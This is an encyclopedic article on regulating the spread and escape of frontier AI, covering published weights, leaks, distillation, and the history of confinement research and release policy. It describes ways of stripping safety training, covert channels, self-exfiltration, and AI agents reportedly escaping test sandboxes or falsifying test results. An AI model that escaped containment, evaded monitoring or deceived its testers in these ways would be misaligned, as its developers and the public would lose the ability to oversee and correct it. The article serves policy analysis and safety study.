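# Preventing the spread and escape of advanced AI systems as goals of regulation

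## What proliferation and uncontainment mean

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pursue two related goals, preventing its proliferation and its uncontainment. Proliferation is the spread of a capable AI system, or of the means to make one, to more actors, some of whom may misuse it. Uncontainment is the failure to keep a system's actions, its access to other computers and the file that makes it work within limits set by its developer or a regulator. Both goals mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

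The two dangers fall into different categories in the usual classification of AI risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Malicious use requires a person who wants to do harm, but a malfunction can happen without one.

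### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. For a frontier model, this takes months and a great deal of money, but copying the file takes far less time and money. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without repeating the training, which is much of the reason the spread of AI is hard to govern.

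Developers offer their models to the public in two main ways. A hosted (or closed) model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and users send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software use the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training code, although people often call the models "open source", as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework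 with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models itself.

Most developers, open or closed, add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they may also run filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. The refusals live in the weights, so a further round of training can remove them. This further training, fine-tuning, is an ordinary and useful procedure: with a modest set of examples a hospital or a translator can adapt a general model to a specialised task or a neglected language. But the same procedure works on refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another needed roughly a hundred examples. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. There is also a technique called abliteration, which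 makes a model stop refusing requests of any kind, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by searching for "abliterated". (That figure counts uploads, many of which are presumably variants of the same few originals.)

Safeguards can also be removed from hosted models, since several providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that compromised the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. It argues that restrictions on open weights therefore miss the more fundamental weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* reports a similar attack on a hosted model but argues that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. Given these figures, the claim about cost looks doubtful. The claim about irreversibility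 is much stronger, because a provider can screen the examples that customers submit, close an account or withdraw the fine-tuning service, and none of these measures works on weights that someone has already downloaded.

### The two goals and their vocabulary

The term "proliferation" comes from arms control, and advocates of international agreements on AI often base their proposals on nuclear treaties. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), defines it for AI as the rapid spread of cutting-edge models through free access, leakage or theft, leading to intentional and unintentional misuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such models, had already identified the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading as one of three problems peculiar to them. The other two are that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly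 and that misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent.

Writers give two reasons for limiting the spread of advanced AI, and these reasons do not always support the same policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that widely available AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that proliferation to foreign adversaries could erode the lead of American companies. A measure that protects this lead may do little to stop terrorists, and if a careful foreign laboratory obtains an American company's model, that harms the company but poses little danger to the public.

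"Uncontainment" is a rare word, and no law appears to use it. The nearest phrase in the policy literature is probably "uncontained AI", which the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) used in *The AI power paradox* to describe a world without adequate AI governance. Legislators write about loss of control and about the escape or exfiltration (unauthorized copying) of weights. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill defines "loss-of-control scenario", and the same phrase appears in the list of reportable incidents in a House bill of July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance*, a page on the AI safety organisation's policy work, noted in November 2025 that policymakers still lacked a uniform definition of loss of control.

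The rare word "uncontainment" is useful in one way, because it covers failures by people as well as by the AI system. If a thief copies a model's weights, containment has failed even though the model has done nothing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) comes close to treating containment in this general sense as a goal of law. It grades national policies partly on whether they restrict the deployment of systems that "cannot be adequately contained or isolated", and it gives the top mark only to comprehensive restrictions on any such system.

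### Five routes past the limits

A system, or its abilities, can get beyond a developer's or a regulator's limits in five ways.

A developer that publishes a model's weights proliferates it by choice. This is a failure of containment only where the developer ignores a limit set by a regulator. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed an international body with the power to take down an extremely dangerous published model, but a takedown removes the public listing, not the copies already downloaded. A regulator's useful options therefore come before release, and CFG suggests staged release, or outright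 restriction, for high-risk models only.

**Leak or theft.** In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, according to CFG, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A state that stole a model's weights to gain an advantage might keep them to itself, but the developer still could not recover the stolen copy. CFG proposes security standards for developers, with audits, modelled on nuclear safety standards.

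Stealing access to a model is less serious than stealing its weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports Google research on criminals who steal companies' API keys and resell the use of hosted models, without taking the weights. One of them made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. But the reselling service he supplied kept announcing outages, probably because victims had found the intrusions and revoked the keys.

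**Distillation** also spreads a model's abilities without moving its weights. A rival sends a hosted model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent under $600 to fine-tune LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. They later took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for making it stayed on the web. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of using distillation on a large scale against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Security standards for weights don't prevent distillation, because a rival only needs to query the model. Identity checks and monitoring for bulk querying might help, although a patient rival can spread the questions over many accounts.

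**Self-exfiltration** occurs when a model copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledged that self-replicating systems were speculative. The defences are largely the same as those against human thieves, except that the developer must also treat the model as a possible insider threat. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. An escaped model of that size would have the same requirements, so one way to look for it is to check hardware that could run it.

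**Action outside authorized bounds.** The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the system does something unauthorized there or through a network connection. The German broadcaster DW reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test left its testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that notices can stop the system, because it still runs on the developer's servers. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill already mentioned, relies on developers having this control. According to the summary from Rep. Lieu's office, it would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system, and to report incidents.

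| Route | Who acts | Can anyone reverse it? | What a regulator could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer | No; downloaded copies remain | Tests before release; staged release; a licence for high-risk models |
| Leak or theft | An insider, a licensed user or an intruder | Hardly ever, and not once copies circulate | Security standards for weights, with audits |
| Distillation | A rival with ordinary or fraudulent access | The provider can close accounts, but the imitation remains | Identity checks on customers; a watch for bulk querying |
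| Self-exfiltration | The model | Only by finding and stopping every copy | Security that treats the model as a possible insider; limits on its network access |
| Action outside authorized bounds | The model, with its weights in place | The developer can stop the system, but not undo harm already done | Sandboxes (closed-off computing environments); monitoring; a shutdown capability; incident reports |

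### How the goals interact

Proliferation makes containment measures less effective. Requiring a developer to be able to shut down its model achieves very little once ten thousand other people are running copies of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question how much proliferation would make an "off switch" (a standing capacity to halt dangerous AI) infeasible. If a model is dangerous enough, one copy held by an uncooperative operator may be enough to do so.

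Tse and colleagues see less of a connection. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release to make it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. As a statement about how often models misbehave, this may well be right: publishing a file does not change how the model inside it acts. It is a weaker statement about what happens afterwards, because the same framework says that developers of open-weight models lose the power to monitor use or roll back a release, and that a fix reaches only those users who choose to install it. (Z.AI also has a commercial interest in the answer.)

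Once a model is public, whoever runs it has to contain it. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere tested an open-weight model from Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a routine cybersecurity task, and the model tried to send short placeholder text to a server in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked it. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers doubted any covert purpose. They thought it more likely that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its own servers, and they complained that Cohere, a potential rival, had steered the model towards the behaviour in its follow-up tests. Whatever the cause, a user who ran the same model without a sandbox would have had no protection, and Alibaba could not have provided any remotely.

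Limiting a model's distribution, however, does not contain it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased model, so strict control over its distribution did not protect the company. Restrictions also hindered the response to the attack. CBS News reports that safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. This is a single case, and a provider could presumably make exceptions for known defenders, but a regulator who pursued only non-proliferation would miss this problem.

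### Containing a system and containing a technology

So far containment has meant holding one system within limits, which can be understood narrowly or broadly. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI system itself. It uses "containment" for these restrictions together with measures in the rest of the world, such as enforcement against a system already at large. It treats containment as successful if the AI does not gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a system could break out of a test environment and still count as contained.

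Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later went to Microsoft AI, uses "containment" in a much broader sense. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) describes it as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that control a technology at every level. He rejects the idea of a "magic box" except in extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. He wants to contain AI as such, chiefly to prevent its proliferation, because he believes every foundational technology has become cheaper and spread. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he gives the example of Europe's printing presses, which grew from one in the 1440s to around a thousand fifty years later. He allows nuclear weapons as a partial and uneasy exception.

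The argument is a little circular, since a technology that had not spread would hardly seem foundational. His own checklist is more useful to a regulator. It includes whether a technology has one purpose or many, whether it consists of atoms or bits, how fast its price is falling, whether it can act without human oversight, and how much strategic advantage it gives a state. AI looks hard to contain on all of these criteria. It looks easier to contain on resource constraints, because advanced chips require highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, but Bremmer and Suleyman concede that controlling chips does little to stop a trained model from spreading.

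An inspector can check whether a particular sandbox held, which is containment in the narrower sense, but not whether humanity has contained AI, which is the wider sense. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman writes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep AI contained in perpetuity. The wider sense does have something like a legal form. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a regime in which the American government would track and license the hardware for frontier systems and license the systems' creation and dissemination. This regime would govern the whole supply of the technology, whereas a containment rule governs one system at a time, and the Institute expects that it would need substantial new legislation.

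## Confinement as a problem in computer science, 1973 to 2021

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrusted programs long before anyone worried about AI systems escaping their test environments. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). He was concerned with programs that leak confidential data. For example, a customer might give confidential payroll figures to a program that someone else wrote and owns. The program needs the figures to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it passes nothing on to its owner.

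Ordinary access controls do not solve this. Designers already knew fairly well how to stop a program from reading files it had no right to, but here the customer has deliberately given the program the data. A leak is also harder to notice than a wrong answer, because it generally leaves no evidence. Lampson therefore wanted a guarantee that any program, while confined, could send information only to its caller. He did not require that every program still work under confinement.

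A single rule, which Lampson called total isolation, would be enough to confine a program. The program keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Lampson judged the rule "quite impractical" because it would forbid even routine operating system services. He relaxed it so that a confined program may call other programs that are either trusted or also confined. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every path through which information could leak.

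Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other storage that the confined program can write and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to see, such as the bill for the service. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how busy the program keeps the machine. Covert channels make full confinement hard because any effect that an outside program can observe, however faint and noisy, can carry a message, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson also doubted that there was any rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

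He did think that designers could block the channels they had found. The caller would specify in advance what the program could send through each legitimate or covert channel, and the operating system would enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Because enforcement might be demanding, he offered a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry. Restricting the form of the bill, for example, could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An engineer can check such a limit on a known channel, though can hardly check that nothing leaks through channels nobody has listed.

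### From secrets to tests of AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the idea to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested developing early AI systems inside sealed virtual worlds, where people could study them before deciding whether to let them out. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers noted that the problem went back to Lampson.

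The only danger to Lampson's customer from the program's answers was that they might be wrong. A very capable AI system, however, might use its answers to persuade an operator to do something dangerous, so confining it also means restricting what it can tell the person it works for.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. Their 2016 paper defined containment by two requirements: the system must not tamper with its environment without authorization, and testers' observations of it must be sound. Disconnecting a computer from the internet may keep the system off the network, but Babcock and colleagues point out that it does not protect the tests or the software that monitors them. If a system did not escape but falsified its test results, its developers might release it, believing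 it was safe.

Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing, not a long-term solution. They hope that developers will eventually build systems that learn what people value and that help their makers correct faults, or at least do not resist. Developers are very unlikely to get this right at the first attempt, so they need somewhere to test early versions. In every major sandboxing product the three researchers examined, people had found critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. The researchers recommended combining several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole container.

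*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, distinguishes confinement, which is built into the system, from containment, which is broader. A metal box that blocks radio signals counts as confinement, even though someone outside the system has to buy and install it. Both are meant to prevent the system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.

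These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. If a system fakes its test results but never leaves its server, Babcock and colleagues would call that a failure of containment, while Barrett and Baum would do so only if the deception eventually led to a decisive advantage. The stricter definition is more practical for a regulator because an inspector can apply it before a test begins.

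Barrett and Baum use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster, to model how containment of a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) could fail. In their model, either developers build the system without containment or the system escapes from it. A review board could make the first failure less likely by requiring containment. That requirement would do much less to prevent escape from containment that is too weak, which is mainly an engineering problem.

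### The argument that containment is incomputable

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use a theorem to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

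The usual proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it cannot be right about all programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues then define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. Another function, Control(R,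 D), uses that answer to block or allow the machine's action.

The proof shows that no procedure can compute Harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes and has no access to the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone, however long it runs.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I and afterwards runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
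3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and does not if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it never does.
5. Since T and I could be any program and any input, Harm would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

To extend this from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program, that D can include any input, and that R has at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

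*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the 2021 paper with the same proof, called "such containment" impossible. The 2021 abstract is slightly more careful, referring instead to "total containment". The published version also allows for approximate methods, whose error rate can be as small as one likes but never zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, makes a much stronger claim.

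### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works for every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide whether what an arbitrary program computes has a given property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length. A developer or a regulator has to judge particular programs, and some of these are entirely predictable, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

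Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver as an example, and it supports the same point. A busy beaver is the Turing machine (a very simple program) that writes the most symbols before halting, among all those with a given number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. Even with five states, the record holder runs for 47,176,870 steps, and when the paper came out, mathematicians had still not determined whether about 40 other five-state machines ever halt. But Alfonseca and colleagues also explain that the problem may be solvable for any particular number of states, although the algorithm must grow more complex without limit as the number rises. In 2024 a group of volunteers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. An AI system is vastly more complicated than a five-state machine, and CSER accepts that its behavior may be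 unpredictable in practice even if no theorem proves that it must be.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer the point about particular programs by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, so checking this one machine would mean checking every program it might run. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. This reply looks weaker now than in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run programs.

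A limit on running time is a better answer. If the operator stops every program after a million steps, anyone can find out whether T halts within that limit by running it in isolation. The halting problem is undecidable only when there is no such limit. But the check may take as much computing as the program itself, and it doesn't settle which results would harm people.

A toy example shows that a program can be contained without predicting its behavior. Suppose R is arbitrarily complicated but can affect the world only through a small gate. After exactly one hour, the gate checks R's output. It switches on a green light if the output is the word "yes" and a red light otherwise, including when R is still running. Predicting which light will come on may be as hard as running R for the hour, but an engineer can establish that it will be one of the two by examining only the gate, and formal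 verification handles such small components well. If neither light can itself do harm, R has no operation corresponding to HarmHumans(), so the proof's assumption fails.

That proviso matters because a wrong answer could kill people if the green light is the signal to open a dam. The gate also doesn't block Lampson's covert channels, since R affects the machine it runs on. The example therefore shows that a boundary can hold without any knowledge of the program behind it, but not that any particular machine has such a boundary.

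Alfonseca and colleagues would not count the machine with two lights as "containable", because their definition requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. Refusing to run any program is computable and prevents all harm from running it, but it also fails their definition. They therefore prove that no control strategy can block every harmful action while allowing every harmless one.

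### The trade-off between usefulness and isolation

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling. They think this is no use for a superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. This may be true, but it is a claim about what people will want from the machine, which computability theory cannot support.

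Chalmers had already raised a similar objection to his own proposal. He argued that a truly leakproof system would be impossible or at least pointless. To be useful, the system must affect people, who must at least observe it, and any observation lets some information out. The people who observe the system can also give it more access.

This seems right as an objection to perfect isolation, but it has less force against a limited channel. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's proposal to let an AI answer only yes or no, which would make manipulation harder. Each answer carries one bit, so twenty answers are enough to learn whether a system rates each of twenty mathematical conjectures as true. Transmitting a one-terabyte file would take eight trillion. A narrow channel can therefore be useful for some purposes but far too small for copying out a large model's weights.

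Most users want far more than yes-or-no answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers confined systems that only answer questions. It concludes that they are not particularly safe, because people could still fall for manipulation or become dependent on the system. But it calls them "strictly safer than general AIs", and developers can add further precautions. The main reply to Chalmers is that partial containment lowers the risk even where it cannot remove it. He largely agreed, at least about early systems, and thought that keeping them in virtual worlds would almost certainly be safer than giving them bodies.

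How much partial containment helps depends on how often people rely on it and whether they can recover from a failure. If a checker wrongly approves one action in a million, it will make about a thousand errors over a billion actions. That might be tolerable if an operator can reverse each error, but unacceptable if a single one could be catastrophic. Barrett and Baum also cite an argument that connecting an AI to the world, rather than isolating it, could increase safety in some circumstances.

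Babcock and colleagues worry that someone will break a security measure to get on with the work if a container is incompatible with researchers' usual tools or too tiresome to configure. They propose light, medium and heavy containment so that developers can match the level to the risk, with the strictest limits on communication reserved for the heavy level. A regulator who required heavy containment for every test might well end up with less containment than one who required it only where the danger justified it.

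Yampolskiy was much stricter, holding that an AI should never leave its box. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined system smarter than humans sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

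## From staged release to the dispute over published weights, 2019 to 2025

Writers on confinement mostly assumed that a system's makers would hold the only copy. In February 2019 the American AI company OpenAI had to decide who else should have a copy of its new language model, GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest of four versions.

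### GPT-2 and staged release

The four versions differed in their number of parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues call this staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI planned to study each version before publishing a larger one, and to give everyone else time to prepare.

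OpenAI spent the nine months monitoring public forums for misuse, including some with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing GPT-2 but no sign that they had the skill or resources to do much with it. Most of the discussion followed the first press coverage and had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought state-sponsored groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, but acknowledged that forums would not reveal the work of states or sophisticated criminals. The finding of minimal misuse therefore applied mainly to the people least able to do harm.

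Outside partners tested the effects of the generated text, using the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story, picked out the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. People judged text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and text from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for genuine Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked results, credibility differed less between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions, so the last release looked like a smaller step than the one before it.

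Text from the larger model was harder to detect. A simple statistical detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time and the largest model's 74% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then built a stronger detector that reached about 95% on the largest model. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be false if machine-written posts were rare. If 100 of a website's 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector misjudged 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six would be false. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely on other signals as well, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

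Meanwhile, other people rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, meant to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would not stop a motivated imitator once they had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions. Staged release gave OpenAI some months, during which it learned a fair amount about the model.

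Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model between stages. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to the same paper. The developer also chooses who gets early access, and testers may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose instead.

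### Structured access and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From 2020, customers sent requests to the company's servers through an API. API access is the usual form of structured access, in which a developer decides who may do what with a model instead of giving everyone a copy. The developer might let the public query the model, let businesses fine-tune it and let a few vetted researchers examine the weights. It can also withdraw access later by closing an account.

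Offering models only through a company's servers limits what researchers and some customers can do with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Built-in safety measures also hinder some legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic speech. Customers who need to keep medical or financial records in-house may be unable to use hosted models to process them.

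Meta tried a middle course with LLaMA by releasing the weights to approved researchers, but they leaked within a week. Vetting recipients is a fragile control because one leak is enough to defeat it. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has only a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1%. Access through an API avoids this weakness because customers never receive the weights.

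In June 2023 two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the leak. Meta went on to publish the successor, Llama 2, in July for almost anyone to download. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024 (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour). Undoing a Llama 2 model's safety training cost a tiny fraction of that, so anyone who modifies a published model, with good intentions or bad, avoids most of the expense of building it.

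### Proliferation becomes a matter for government

Three documents published in 2023 turned the worry into proposals for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July by Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have some means of enforcing the standards, possibly licences. Under the standards, developers would have to assess a model's risks before deployment, while they could still decide not to publish it, and let outsiders scrutinise the model.

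In August, Bremmer and Suleyman went further and called for something like a non-proliferation regime. They argued that AI governance had to be watertight because a single defecting country or leaked model could undo it. They wanted the United States and China to manage their rivalry and keep dangerous systems from spreading, as the superpowers had done, imperfectly, with nuclear weapons. The comparison is weakest on preventing spread, where their argument relied on it most. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but a model fits on a few disks and can be copied without removing the original.

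President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was much more modest, but it had legal force. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (without people labelling the examples);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters and applies in many contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or could do so after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

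The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The definition covered both proliferation and escape. It also counted a model as dangerous even if the developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because people can easily remove them.

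The order required developers of the largest such models to tell the government about their training, security and safety test results. It asked the Commerce Department for a report on publishing weights but did not forbid anyone to publish them. The department delivered the report before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The report's method came largely from an academic argument about how to measure risk.

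### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues complained that people on each side of the dispute were measuring different things. A study might show that an open-weight model can describe a dangerous pathogen, but anyone can find much of the same information on the internet. They proposed to assess marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their framework, which they adapted from computer security, has six steps. One of their own examples is the use of open models to find flaws in software automatically:

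1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search programs for flaws they can exploit.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Without any open model, attackers already have tools for the job. Fuzzers, for instance, bombard a program with odd inputs until something breaks. Attackers also have a standing advantage, because they need to find only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
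3. **Establish the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. They can pay outsiders to report flaws, and they can arrange their defences in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search successfully with open models. A closed provider can monitor its customers, but this helps less than one might think, since a search for flaws looks much the same whether the customer means to repair them or exploit them.
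5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too. Researchers had already used one to make a popular fuzzer cover more of a program's code, and defenders know their own systems better than intruders do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

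Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The same steps gave the opposite result for making sexual images of people without their consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular victim on an ordinary laptop or phone, and the available defences were poor. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, and favoured action against models specially adapted for the purpose and against the distribution of the images.

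The sixth step has proved the most useful for the software example because it records what would have to change for the conclusion to fail. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser" (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Mythos is a hosted model, so this is not direct evidence about open weights. But it casts doubt on the assumption about attack and defence, and anyone who still relies on the 2024 assessment should redo it.

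Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They claimed that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

The framework was not meant to settle whether to publish a given model. Kapoor and colleagues say that it does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of not publishing or address dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which an AI system takes over, calling them speculative. That omission narrowed the debate considerably. The executive order had listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but the method that came to dominate the argument over published weights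 assessed deliberate misuse by people.

### The American report of July 2024

The Commerce Department gave the task to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted the idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed models, if it exceeded the risk from other technologies or smaller models, and if future releases would add to what people could already download.

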